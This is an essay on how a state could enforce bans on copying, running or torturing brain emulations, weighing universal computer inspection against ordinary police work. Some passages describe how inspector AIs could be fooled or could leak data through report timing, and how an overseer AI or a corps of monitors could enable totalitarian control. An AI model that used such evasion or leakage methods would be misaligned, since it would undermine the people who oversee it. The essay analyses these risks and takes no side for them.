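# Enforcing protections for digital persons across borders and on hidden servers

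## What would have to be enforced, and where

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing a particular brain in software. Nobody has yet done it with a human brain. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), in a passage reproduced in Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), describes scanning the brain's structure in fine detail, building a software model of its physiology from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware. If the model is faithful enough, essentially the same chains of cause and effect will occur in the program as in the brain.

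This match in inner causes separates an emulation from an imitation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can write in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would either find the memory, because it carries the brain's trace of it, or report that there was none. Someone who steals an emulation therefore has something much closer to the person than any collection of their letters and recordings.

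The work has three parts. Researchers record the activity of a living brain, map its wiring after death by cutting the preserved tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick, and fit a computer model to the results. For humans, all three are at an early stage. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show single synapses (the junctions between neurons) measures about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, images of an entire human brain at a resolution of ten nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. One team has run a simulation called "Digital Twin Brain" with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, but they estimated the connections from medical scans that divide the brain into blocks three millimetres across, so it contains nobody's actual wiring. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital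 twin of human* (2026) describes a newer project that will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. By the standard of Zanichelli and colleagues, that too looks like a simulation, since the model will learn from signals such as blood flow and not from a map of any one person's synapses.

Work on fruit flies is much further along. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, some 166,000 neurons in all. Eleven days later, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) described how hobbyists had connected the fly's wiring to the video games Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber, to a robot, and to a cryptocurrency account. Mineault writes that "we have not uploaded flies" and that the virtual fly brains are not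 conscious. The map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their strength or timing, and most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. Still, the episode shows roughly how fast a brain file spreads once it is public.

A digital person is a person who exists as running or stored software. The essay *digital people would be an even bigger deal* describes a computer simulation of a specific person in a virtual environment, who reacts to virtual hunger or a virtual inbox as the original would react to real ones. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex “fidelity” tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, see no fundamental reason why such a simulation could not behave indistinguishably from the biological original. It is harder to say whether it would feel anything. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions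 Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious. Chomanski reports the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's objection that consciousness may depend on the brain's particular hardware, for instance on its constant conversion between electrical and chemical signals, in which case a simulation that behaved exactly like the original might not suffer at all.

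### The acts that the law forbids

Suppose that human emulations are possible and conscious, and that a legislature has accepted the moral case for protecting them and enacted a ban. Whether anybody can enforce the ban depends on which acts it covers.

Unauthorised copying means duplicating a stored scan, or a running person, without consent. Unauthorised running means starting a stored scan without consent, or keeping a person running who wants to stop. Torture means deliberately causing a running person severe suffering, whether or not the run was lawful. Bostrom and Shulman consider the piracy of such software "tantamount to kidnapping and human trafficking", which suggests how serious unauthorised copying and running would be.

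Copying, running and torturing an emulation leave very different traces. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing to alert its owner. Running the emulation takes hardware, electricity and time. Torture happens inside the run, and from outside a tormented emulation may look just like a contented one, with the same program drawing about the same power. If the scan was stolen, police who find the run can stop it without proving cruelty, because the run is already an offence. But if a host has permission to run someone and then abuses them, proving that the run took place does not establish an offence.

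Digital persons are also vulnerable in a way that adult humans seldom are. Sandberg, quoted by Chomanski, says that their software and mental states can be "erased or changed by anybody with access to the system", and that they can suffer "undetectable violations such as illicit copying". Chomanski also cites the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who compare the manager of a simulated world to a god. The manager can adjust an inhabitant's psychology directly, stage disasters, or return everything to an earlier save point. *Secure homes for digital people* warns that somebody could obtain a person's code and run large numbers of copies in horrible conditions.

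Chomanski compares emulations to very small children, who depend on someone else for everything they need, except that an emulation with adult abilities might remain in that position for its whole existence. This dependence makes enforcement harder, because most crimes come to light when a victim complains, and a digital person can complain only through a channel that the operator (whoever controls the machine) leaves open. The operator can also restore a state saved before the abuse began, so that even a rescued victim has no memory of it to testify about.

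### From suspicion to rescue

The literature on digital minds has more to say about what protection they deserve than about how to deliver it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *digital minds must be protected from torture*, lists the technical feasibility of enforcement among the topics that deserve a closer look. The problem becomes easier to handle in pieces. To enforce the ban in any single case, the authorities have to:

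1. learn that a run exists;
2. find the machine;
3. identify the operator;
4. have legal power over that person or that machine;
5. obtain evidence that a court will accept;
6. stop the run without destroying the victim.

The order can vary. Police may well start from a suspect and only then look for a machine. But failure at any one point can leave the victim where they are, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others.

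Stopping the run has no close parallel in ordinary cybercrime, where officers can switch off a server and deal with its contents later. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg points out that emulations can be "stopped, deleted, restored from backups", and he describes partial deaths, in which a restored person loses the memories formed since the last backup. A raid that cuts the power therefore need not kill the victim, but it may erase hours or months of their life, depending on how often the operator saved. If the disk locks itself on shutdown, restoring the victim may become impossible. One seizure is also not enough if copies exist elsewhere. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one, so on their view police who stop one of two identical runs have stopped half the harm.

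According to Bostrom and Shulman, subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so a delay in enforcement can also be longer or shorter for a digital person than for the investigators. If an emulation runs at ten times human speed, a six-month wait for foreign evidence lasts five years for the person inside. The Digital Twin Brain ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time, and an emulation at that speed would experience the same six months as less than three days.

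The closest police experience is with images of child sexual abuse, but the analogy holds for only part of the problem. An image is a fixed file that people trade, and its copies are much alike, so an investigator who has one copy can compute a short code from it and search for matching files. A stolen scan stored on a disk is fairly similar. The similarity ends when someone runs the scan, because the state of a running mind changes from moment to moment and the operator has no need to send it to anyone. The only signs outside the machine may be its electricity use and whatever output the operator chooses to release. The evidence also differs, because an image records a crime against the child, while a stored scan proves unlawful possession but does not show what anyone has done to the person since.

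Bostrom and Shulman make another comparison, with the services that protect children from abuse, because someone could create, imprison, copy or mistreat a digital mind "all within a computer". That is closer to the running case, since the harm happens in private and produces no file to trade. But a mistreated child usually meets a teacher, doctor or neighbour at some point, while a digital person meets only those the operator lets in.

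### Two test cases

Two invented cases will test each proposal. Both begin in Germany, where a woman named Anna has allowed a clinic to scan her brain and store the scan, and has agreed to nothing else. An employee of the clinic copies the scan. Present mapping methods require a dead brain, so Anna might not be alive to notice the theft, but the cases do not depend on whether she is.

In the commercial case, the employee starts Anna on servers rented in a country that has no law against it, and sells access to customers in several other countries. The business has to advertise, take payments, pay a hosting company and answer its customers, so the police may learn of it from an informer, a bank or a disgusted buyer. Stopping the run is harder than detecting it. German investigators may be able to name the hosting company, but they have no authority to enter its premises, and the local police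 see no crime to investigate.

In the solitary case, the employee takes the scan home and runs it on a computer with no network connection. Enforcement faces few legal obstacles, because the suspect, machine, victim and evidence are all in Germany and a judge can order a search. But with no customers or payments to trace, the police may never have a reason to request a search unless the clinic notices the copying or the employee talks. Nobody yet knows how much computing power a human emulation would require, so it is unclear whether a machine that fits in a house could run one.

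Chomanski briefly discusses secret runs in a footnote and is fairly hopeful. He expects that creating emulations would take a lot of money and staff, that a secret becomes harder to keep as more people share it, and that protectors might detect hidden laboratories by their energy use. The argument about staff applies to a laboratory that scans brains and partly to the commercial case. It hardly applies to the solitary case, because the clinic has already done the work that needs many people and the thief has stolen the result.

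Both cases also begin with a clinic failing to keep a scan secure, and preventing that may matter more than anything the police do later. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) connects the risks of brain emulation to the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. Its argument is about geopolitical instability, but the safety of one person's scan depends on the same balance.

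### Four obstacles that people run together

Enforcement can be difficult because a computer is abroad, its location is hidden, its contents are encrypted, or it is privately owned. Each of these difficulties can occur without the others, but talk of a "data haven" tends to merge them into the idea of a computer that no one can reach. A data haven is a place or host that promises to keep data beyond other countries' legal reach, which the company HavenCo tried to be from a sea platform off England.

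If the server is abroad, at a published address, with unencrypted disks and an account in the employee's own name, the police have the information they need but may not act on it without the other state's help. If the server is in Munich but runs as an onion service, people reach it through the Tor network, which conceals its address. German law applies in full, but the police cannot enforce it until somebody works out which building to search. If officers have the computer and a valid warrant but the disk is encrypted, they still cannot read what it holds or show that Anna is on it. If the computer is unencrypted and in the employee's spare room, a search would expose it within the hour, but the privacy of the home protects it, and no outside provider can see what it runs and report it.

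The obstacles also arise at different steps. Private ownership mostly prevents the police from learning that a run exists, concealment prevents them from finding the machine, and distance deprives them of legal power. Encryption prevents them from reading the evidence and may complicate the rescue. A remedy for one obstacle may therefore do nothing for another. Even if a treaty opened every foreign data centre to German warrants, police would still need a way to decrypt the disks, and having one would not give them the right to use it abroad. The commercial case initially involves only distance, though a careful operator can add concealment and encryption. The solitary case combines private ownership with any encryption the employee has switched on.

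People who take the problem seriously tend to hold one of three views. Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run digital minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers. Others would rely on ordinary police work, following tips, payments and suspects as in any serious crime, and would accept that some offenders will escape. A third group thinks digital persons are best defended by their own means, through locks on their code, ownership of their hardware and the freedom to leave. This view draws on Sandberg's proposed safeguards and Chomanski's case for a right to change protectors.

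## The case for inspecting every computer that could run a mind

Bostrom and Shulman base their view on a prediction that, if digital minds become common, much of what matters morally and economically will happen inside computers. A government that could not inspect those computers could not see what happens to many of its citizens. It might miss thefts as well as abuse. Copies of a mind may earn their living from their shared know-how, and a pirate who steals one of them could ruin the rest. Criminal or misaligned AIs (ones whose goals conflict with human interests) may need close surveillance. Governments would also have to enforce laws on minimum wages, workplace safety, gambling and drugs inside computers if most people work and spend their time there.

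The paper offers its propositions "very tentatively", and its authors say they are not ready to endorse them officially. They write only that some counterpart to child protection services "may be needed" to deal with abuse, and in 2023 they thought it premature to call for government regulation. The argument below is firmer than theirs because a firm version is easier to test.

### Four premises

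As far as it concerns the protection of digital persons, the case for inspection rests on four premises:

1. Someone can abuse a digital person entirely inside a machine.
2. Nobody outside the machine will see it.
3. The harm is as grave as the same treatment of a human being.
4. Only inspection of the machine will reveal it.

The case of the lone employee supports inspection well, because nobody else is involved. The clinic's records may show that he copied Anna, but somebody has to look at the machine to learn whether he has started the copy and what he has done to her since.

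In the commercial case the abuse also happens inside a machine, but paying customers see it and may tell the police, so inspection is not the only way to discover the crime. An inspector could still find out how many copies of Anna the business runs and what happens to the copies that no customer visits, which outsiders may not know.

The premise about the seriousness of the wrong holds equally in both cases if Anna's emulation is conscious. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a principle of "substrate non-discrimination", which holds that two beings with the same functions and the same experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. On that principle, torturing Anna's emulation is as bad as torturing Anna.

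Even if all four premises are true, they show only that some victims will go undiscovered without inspection. The case for state inspection also requires that inspection would work and would do less harm than it prevents. Most of the disagreement is about those two claims.

### An inspector that forgets

Whoever searches a private computer for a captive sees everything else on it too, including letters, medical records and trade secrets. Bostrom and Shulman propose to avoid this by giving the job to a digital mind. A search would go roughly as follows:

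1. The authorities publish the inspector's source code, so that anyone can check how it works.
2. They give a copy of the inspector full access to the machine.
3. The inspector examines the stored files and the running programs.
4. It reports whether criminal activity is taking place, and nothing else.
5. It discards its memories of the search.

A human officer cannot forget on command, but a digital inspector can return to a state saved before the search began.

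Inspection requires a mind because some distinctions take judgement. Bostrom and Shulman would allow a contented digital actor to play a character in pain, as human actors do. Some digital persons may also choose to spend time in harsh simulated worlds, as people now choose to climb mountains. A simple scanner that looked for screams would flag both along with real victims.

Bostrom and Shulman cite two earlier works for the idea of the inspector. One is Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016, pp. 171–174), a forecast of a society of brain emulations. The other, Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), addresses a different problem. Two states that distrust each other want a treaty to restrict dangerous technology. Neither will sign without inspections, but each fears that the other's inspectors would be spies. Shulman proposes a joint team, to which each state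 contributes copies of emulations it trusts. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering. All the members can examine the same sensory feeds, and each has its own way to alert the world to a violation. Their messages are public and too short to hide codes. The members also regularly return to saved states, so a country can let them in without worrying that what they learn will help an attacker.

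The later proposal keeps the forgetting and the open code but uses them to protect a computer's owner instead of a state. It also replaces the joint team with an inspector, which makes trust harder to establish.

An inspector that remembers nothing cannot testify in court, so its report could at most justify an ordinary search, and the operator may have erased Anna by the time officers arrive. The authorities could let the inspector freeze the machine when it finds a crime, but then it would have the power to act on other people's computers as well as to look at them. If officers preserve the machine's contents, the defence can run a fresh copy of the same inspector on those contents and see whether it reaches the same verdict, which partly makes up for the lack of testimony.

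### What each side would have to trust

The owner of the computer has to believe that the published code is the code that runs, that it contains no hidden functions, and that nothing leaves the machine except the verdict. The last condition is hard to meet because a yes-or-no verdict carries only one bit, but a dishonest inspector could send more by choosing when to report. If it can pick any of 1,024 distinguishable moments, each visit leaks a further ten bits, and 26 visits are enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key. Fixing the time of the report in advance closes this channel, just as Shulman's rule of short public messages closes others.

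The authorities have to believe that the inspector sees the whole machine and that nobody has interfered with the inspector. If the inspector runs on the owner's hardware, it is in the same position as Anna. The owner could pause it, edit it, or show it a harmless copy of the system while the real one runs elsewhere.

Publishing the code also reveals less about a mind than about ordinary software. If the inspector is an emulation, its character depends on the details of one particular brain, and the program that runs it reveals little about them. To let outsiders check its motives, the authorities would have to release the whole mind, and then any criminal could practice on copies of it. Bostrom and Shulman themselves warn that exact copies could be used in experiments to find a mind's psychological weaknesses, and that an attack perfected on one copy would work on all the others. Shulman's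 joint team largely avoids this problem because only the program around the team is open source, and each side vouches for its own members.

Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar difficulty with "treaty bots", AIs that two rivals build to enforce an agreement between them. The rivals could build the bot together, but this fails if one of them plants a subtle flaw that the other cannot detect. The less skilled side could instead design the bot and let the more skilled side inspect it, but then the less skilled side must be able to build one that works. In searches of private computers, the public would be the less skilled side. A government that wanted its citizens' trust might therefore let civil liberties groups design the inspector and keep only the right to test it, provided those groups could build one good enough to find Anna.

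The inspector may also be a digital person with claims of its own. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a digital mind capable of informed consent should not work without it. They add that consent is not always enough, since one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". Shulman imagines a state that runs one monitor per ordinary resident, so half its population would be monitors whose memories it regularly erases. An inspector with no feelings would avoid this problem, but it might not be able to judge what Anna feels.

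### An overseer, an association or a chip

The inspector visits one machine at a time. A more sweeping proposal is for a single AI to oversee all computation, acting as the operating system of every computer in the world. It could look into any program, and would leave people alone unless it found abuse. This would deal with both test cases, because no foreign or private server would be beyond its reach. But it presupposes a world power that does not exist. Shulman thinks that joint inspection could lead to one if enough groups of emulations joined. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to the 2010 paper, Hanson takes this as support for the belief that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. A single overseer would also be a single point of failure, because nobody would be left to correct it if its designers gave it a mistaken idea of abuse.

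A voluntary version would start with an association that anyone may join. Members deal only with other members, accept surprise inspections of their computers, and face expulsion if an inspector finds that they have mistreated an emulation. These rules would not help Anna, because the employee would not join, and if he were already a member, expelling him would leave her where she is. The proposal therefore adds a rule that the association will use force to keep everyone outside it from acquiring the technology to make emulations. The association would then begin to resemble a state, and it would need wide public agreement before it could prevail over those who refused to join. Even without the rule on force, membership could serve as a mark of good conduct. A clinic might agree to store scans only with members, which would protect its patients from careless hosts, though not from people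 who steal scans.

A third variant builds the inspection into the hardware. Every chip on sale would contain a detector that recognises suffering and stops the program causing it. No information about the owner would leave the machine, so a corrupt official would be less of a threat. The detector would also work in countries with no law against abuse, as long as the manufacturer installed it and nobody removed it. It is therefore the only one of the three variants that could help in the commercial case without a world government or a treaty. Its designers would have to decide what happens to the victim, since an abrupt stop could erase Anna's most recent memories. They would also have to define suffering precisely enough for a circuit to detect it, and nobody knows how to do that.

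### Searches without suspicion

Suppose the association's rules applied to homes. Members would accept surprise visits to check whether they were mistreating their children, spouses, elderly relatives or pets, and the association would use force to stop non-members from living with anyone. Hardly anyone would join, even though domestic abuse is common, serious and usually hidden. Police may enter a home if they have reason to suspect abuse, but under these rules every household would expect an inspection at any moment.

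The same objection applies to the comparison with child protection. Child protection services mostly act on reports from people who know the child, and they do not search every house. The analogy therefore supports an agency with the power to enter a suspect's computer, but it does not directly support monitoring all computers. Defenders of inspection can reply that Anna has no teacher or doctor to report her abuse, and that routine inspections would make up for this by having someone outside the household see her regularly.

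They can also point out that the forgetful inspector removes much of what people dislike about a search. An officer who searches a bedroom remembers everything he sees, whereas the inspector would leave behind only a single word. This is a good answer to the fear of exposure, but a weaker one for people who object to living under permanent suspicion or who do not believe that the inspector forgets.

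Surprise visits would also have to be frequent. If each computer has a one per cent chance of a visit each day, an abuser will wait 100 days on average for the first one, and about one in forty will go a whole year without one. An emulation running at ten times human speed would experience those 100 days as nearly three years. Protecting fast minds would take something close to continuous monitoring, which is much harder to justify than an occasional visit.

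### The inspector as a danger

To find Anna, an inspector must be able to read every file on the machine, and anyone who can read a stored mind can copy it. Universal inspection therefore creates the kind of access that the thief at the clinic abused on every computer that houses a digital person. Bostrom and Shulman note that cyberattacks may favour an attacker who can exploit one weakness shared by many targets, and that in a mostly digital population a breach "could risk mass murder or alteration". An inspection program installed everywhere would be such a weakness. Engineers could reduce the danger by giving the inspector read-only access, so that an intruder could not alter anyone, but the intruder could still steal copies.

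A government could also misuse the system without breaking into it. The list of laws that might be enforced inside computers already includes bans on gambling and drugs, and once inspectors are in place, a regime could add dissent to the list of offences they look for just by changing their software. Shulman acknowledges that the same mass of loyal monitors could enforce a liberal constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Such a regime could be permanent because copies that keep returning to the same saved state never grow tired of it or lose faith in it. For digital persons, the result could be worse than the crimes the system was meant to stop, since a private abuser controls only the victims on his own machines, while an abusive inspectorate would have access to everyone.

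The usual remedy is to divide the power. Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to jointly supervise and control any autonomous AI security force, and in Shulman's teams each member can raise the alarm independently. Such arrangements make secret abuse harder, but they offer little protection if all the supervisors want the same thing or if one of them gains control of the rest.

### Machines outside the scheme

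Inspectors can check only the computers they can find and access. Old machines would lack the new chips, and some owners would build their own. Others would encrypt what they run, and Bostrom and Shulman expect encryption to make some things easier to conceal. It is also unclear which machines should count as able to run a mind. Bostrom and Shulman think that significant degrees of consciousness require significant computation, which suggests that a law could exempt small devices. But a computer too slow to run Anna at normal speed may still run her slowly if it has enough memory. At a thousandth of normal speed, she would live through about nine hours in a year. A threshold based on speed would miss her computer, while one based on memory might cover many ordinary computers.

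Whole countries may also refuse inspection. Shulman expects that strict national rules on emulations could carry large economic costs, and that other countries might drop theirs to avoid falling behind. Bostrom and Shulman advise the most concerned countries against adopting burdensome rules alone. The country that hosts the servers in the commercial case is unlikely to admit inspectors. Inspectors would then reach the solitary offender in Germany but not the business abroad, which may be running many more copies of Anna.

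### Telling whether code suffers

An inspector also needs a test for whether a program suffers, and there is no agreed one. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge considerable disagreement about what makes a system conscious. Outward behaviour is a poor guide. They describe a simple learning program that controls a virtual animal and receives a penalty whenever certain sensors fire. It would learn to cradle an injured limb and seek out virtual painkillers, the sort of behaviour scientists use to identify pain in animals. An inspector who relied on behaviour might shut down a video game because its characters acted this way, and might miss a victim whom the operator had prevented from reacting.

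Reading the code also has limits. For any program P that does not involve Anna, someone could write a second program that runs P and then starts Anna if P finishes. An inspector who could always tell from the code whether a program would start Anna could therefore tell whether P will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this for every program. Inspectors can still watch what a machine is doing now without predicting everything it might do later, and the authorities can forbid programs that nobody can analyse. But if an inspector finds a paused mind and cannot tell from its stored state what will happen to it next, the surest way to find out is to run the program, which may cause the suffering that the law forbids.

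Emulations are the easiest case. An emulation works as a human brain does, so an inspector could look for the patterns that accompany pain in human brains. Running a stolen scan is itself an offence, so there the inspector only has to recognise that the program is a person and check whether she gave permission. It is harder when the host has permission. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone can engineer a digital mind's consent, so a host might alter a resident until she agrees to treatment she would once have refused. An inspector that checked only for permission would miss the alteration, and one that looked further would have to decide whether her present wishes are really her own.

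## The case for relying on ordinary police work

Supporters of ordinary police work would treat the abuse of digital persons like other computer crimes. The police would keep arresting offenders and seizing their machines, but would never eliminate the abuse entirely. Most countries already handle online fraud and illegal gambling this way. A state could end online gambling by banning computers, but none thinks that would be worthwhile. Supporters of police work object to routine inspection of private machines for the same reason. They think a ban on torturing Anna is well worth having, even if some people break it and get away with it.

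The case for relying on ordinary police work depends on how much a state can do about people it cannot reach directly, and on how much harm uncaught offenders do.

### Acting on what is within reach

Goldsmith (1998), in *Against Cyberanarchy*, argues that states can regulate foreign websites, though many writers on internet law in the 1990s thought anyone could escape national law by moving a site abroad. He agrees that a state can enforce its laws mainly against people who live or keep assets in its territory. But a foreign website usually depends on people and equipment there too. The state can punish the site's users, make internet providers block it, and forbid banks to handle its payments. Determined users will get round all of these measures, but Goldsmith replies that the measures only have to make the forbidden act difficult or risky enough to reduce it to an acceptable level, and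 that few laws of any kind do better.

He later developed the argument with Tim Wu in the book *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006). *Enforcing Law Online*, Kerr's (2007) review of the book, retells its main examples. In one, a French judge ordered the American company Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi goods. Yahoo protested that it could not do so without closing the auctions to everyone, but it closed them because it owned assets in France that the court could seize. Governments can also pressure search engines and card companies, and although users can work around the resulting restrictions, most do not bother.

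The evidence on file sharing is more mixed. In Kerr's summary, the record industry's lawsuits had seriously reduced the use of file-sharing services. Five years later, Grimmelmann (2012), in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, thought that seven years of lawsuits had done little to stop people from sharing files. That is discouraging for Anna, because a stolen scan is also a file that people can copy at home for free.

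In the commercial case, Germany could prosecute German customers and forbid German banks to pay the business. That might close the business if most of its customers were German. But Goldsmith is mainly concerned with harm that a foreign site causes inside the state, such as gambling losses or damage to a reputation. Anna suffers on a server abroad, so keeping Germans away from her helps only if nobody else pays to keep her running.

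### What happened to HavenCo

The best-known attempt to escape this kind of pressure began on an anti-aircraft platform that Britain had built in the North Sea, seven miles off the English coast, during the Second World War. According to Grimmelmann, a former pirate radio broadcaster, Roy Bates, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it the Principality of Sealand. In 1968 a British court acquitted him on firearms charges because the platform stood outside British waters, which strengthened his claim to rule an independent state.

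HavenCo's founders, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, met on the Caribbean island of Anguilla in 1998. They wanted to host data that other governments prohibited, but gambling and pornography were illegal in Anguilla, and a court there could shut a company down. HavenCo opened in 2000 on Sealand, which had hardly any laws, and promised servers beyond the reach of any foreign court. Armed guards would protect the machines, and the server rooms would be filled with nitrogen so that nobody could enter without breathing equipment. The company hoped eventually to keep customers' data encrypted even while programs were processing it, so that HavenCo itself could not tell what it was hosting. The founders thought that revenue might reach $65 million by the end of the third year. They turned some business away, including spam, the laundering of drug money and child pornography.

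Very little of this came true. HavenCo had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. There was no nitrogen, and visitors could not see the server rooms in the south tower because the rooms were empty. The cable link to England was late, and then the firm providing service through it went bankrupt, causing a two-month outage. The satellite link that HavenCo used instead was about as fast as a good home connection. Lackey estimated that hosting on Sealand cost ten times as much as on land.

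HavenCo's end came after a quarrel about films. In May 2002 an entrepreneur proposed to stream films from Sealand, playing each DVD he had bought to one customer at a time. Sealand could have made this legal, but the Bates family refused because they feared that the United States would press Britain to act against them. Lackey decided to leave, and that November he and the family agreed that Sealand would take over the company and restructure its debts. By his account, they broke the agreement within days, shut him out and seized the computers he had left behind. Bates's son Michael disputes this. Lackey said that he was owed $220,000, but suing would have meant asking a foreign court to overrule Sealand, and HavenCo's business depended on the claim that no foreign court could do so. By the end of 2008 the company's website was offline.

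Goldsmith and Wu attribute HavenCo's failure to governments' power over intermediaries, especially banks. Grimmelmann considers this correct but incomplete. Gambling companies that wanted to take payments in a country had to incorporate there, and then they usually rented servers there too. As Lackey put it, "Sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support from banks, etc." A firm that kept its records on Sealand still had managers elsewhere, and a judge could jail them until they produced the records. HavenCo also needed law for its own protection. It relied on international law to keep Britain out and on Sealand's law to restrain the Bates family, who in practice could do as they liked.

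This is only partly reassuring for the commercial case. A business that sold access to Anna would also need banks, network suppliers and customers, and many of them would be in countries that forbid the trade. But the employee can rent servers in an ordinary country that has working courts, a good network and no law against what he is doing, so he does not need a sea platform. Grimmelmann gives two examples: American servers host hate speech that is illegal in Europe, and European servers host gambling that is illegal in the United States. He adds that professional criminals had no use for HavenCo, since they could rent a server with a stolen credit card or hijack other people's computers. Some lawbreakers had cheaper options than HavenCo, so its failure does not mean that they had nowhere to go.

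### The reporting system for child abuse images

Even HavenCo refused to host child pornography, which shows how widely people condemn it. The international effort against it is the closest thing to a working model for protecting digital persons. That effort centres on the CyberTipline, a clearing house run by the American National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

Most reports begin with an internet company. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 78 companies voluntarily check the files on their systems against the centre's list of 12.1 million codes, each computed from a known image or video. American law requires a company that becomes aware of suspected material to report it. NCMEC's analysts label new files by content and the child's apparent age. Its software recognises files it has received before, which leaves the analysts more time for images of children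 who may still be in danger. If the company has supplied enough detail, the centre works out where the offence took place and sends the report to the police there. It has partners in 170 countries and territories.

In 2025 the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports, containing 61.8 million files. The public sent only about 170,000, and about 5,700 came directly from victims. Five companies sent more than three quarters of company reports. In 77 per cent of cases the user was outside the United States. NCMEC passed on about 53,000 reports as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

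NCMEC's report does not record how many of the 21.3 million led to an arrest or a rescue, so the figures show how busy the system is but not how often it succeeds.

The report totals also don't measure how much abuse takes place. Fewer than half of the images that companies sent in 2025 were unique, and images of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. The totals also depend on the counting method. They fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. According to the campaign group Fight the New Drug, NCMEC attributes the drop to changes in reporting, including a new way of bundling reports of viral material, and warns that it does not mean less harm. Many reports are also useless to the police. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) describes 1.1 million reports from Amazon's AI services that contained no actionable information.

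The number of reports depends most of all on what companies may look for. When European law stopped them from scanning for child sexual abuse material in December 2020, reports concerning the EU fell by about 58 per cent, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. This is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on police work instead of inspection. The police follow up leads in the ordinary way, but most of the leads exist because companies check their customers' files without suspecting anyone in particular.

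A similar system could catch the employee if he uploaded Anna's scan to one of the large providers, but he doesn't need to do that in either test case. In the commercial case he can choose a host that checks nothing, and in the solitary case there is no host. Even cooperative companies take 2.6 days on average to remove an image or video after a notice from NCMEC, and the wait would feel longer to a fast emulation.

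### How bans spread

The CyberTipline can send reports to so many countries partly because their police already treat the images as a crime. A new ban on abusing digital persons would start without that advantage. Nadelmann (1990), in *Global prohibition regimes*, studied how earlier bans spread, including those on piracy, slavery and drug trafficking. *Nadelman* (2008), a set of reading notes that quotes the article at length, gives the usual sequence:

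1. Most societies accept the activity, and governments often take part in it.
2. Legal scholars, religious groups and other campaigners persuade people that it is evil.
3. They press every state to make it a crime and to sign treaties against it.
4. Police in much of the world act against it, and international bodies coordinate them.
5. In some cases the activity survives only on a small scale and in obscure places.

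Whether a ban reaches the last stage depends mainly on the nature of the crime and how well police methods work against it, and new technology can change both. States that refuse to conform can also greatly damage a ban. A slave trader needed ships, harbours and buyers, which other people could see. A drug laboratory can fit in a kitchen, and the drug trade has survived a century of treaties. The commercial case is more like the slave trade, since the business must find customers and take their money. The solitary case is closer to the kitchen laboratory, except that the employee does not have to sell anything.

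Nadelmann also found that bans that become global usually mirror the criminal laws of the dominant states and concern activities that cross borders. Germany's ban would therefore be much more likely to spread if more powerful countries adopted it.

### Whether torture pays

Police work is also easier if few people want to commit the crime. Hanson, the economist who wrote *The Age of Em*, argues that torture is rarely profitable, so most of what emulations experience will not be torture. Some cruel people may be rich enough to pay for a lot of it, but it would still be a small share of emulated life. He thinks anyone troubled by the total amount of torture, whatever its share, should be troubled by any future in which the population grows.

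This is a good reply to people who would rather prevent emulation altogether, but it is less helpful for deciding how hard to enforce a ban. If a city doubles in size and has twice as many murders, each resident is as safe as before, but twice as many people are killed, and the police should still try to catch the murderers.

The argument also covers fewer cases than the law does. Running unauthorised copies of a stolen person could be very profitable if the person had valuable skills and the thief put the copies to work. In commercial abuse, customers may be paying for the cruelty itself. A solitary abuser needs no profit, only enough money for the hardware and electricity. A human brain uses about 20 watts, and if computers ever become as efficient, powering a captive digital person will cost about as much as leaving a light bulb on.

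### One machine with many victims

Kerr suggests that a law's success on the internet depends partly on how much compliance it needs to achieve its purpose. Copyright law can work tolerably well while many people break it, because a record company only needs enough paying customers. A ban on torturing emulations may need much higher compliance, because some offenders can do far more harm than others.

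Suppose the police catch 99 offenders out of 100. Each of the 99 ran one copy of Anna at human speed for a year, for a total of 99 years of captivity. The offender they missed ran 100 copies at ten times human speed over the same year, for a total of 1,000 years. If every copy counts separately, as Bostrom and Shulman hold, that one offender is responsible for more than 90 per cent of the harm, and will add another 1,000 years of captivity next year. Making the crime harder or riskier to commit may not help much either, since it mostly discourages casual offenders, and the one the police missed is unlikely to be casual.

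A defender of police work can answer that harm on this scale is harder to hide. Even if computers were as efficient as the brain and power use rose in proportion to speed, 100 copies running at ten times human speed would draw 20 kilowatts, about as much as 16 average American homes. Present computers are far less efficient. The worst offenders would therefore need the most equipment and have the largest electricity bills, which suppliers and neighbours would be more likely to notice. This argument becomes weaker as hardware improves, and it doesn't apply to a single captive who uses no more power than a light bulb.

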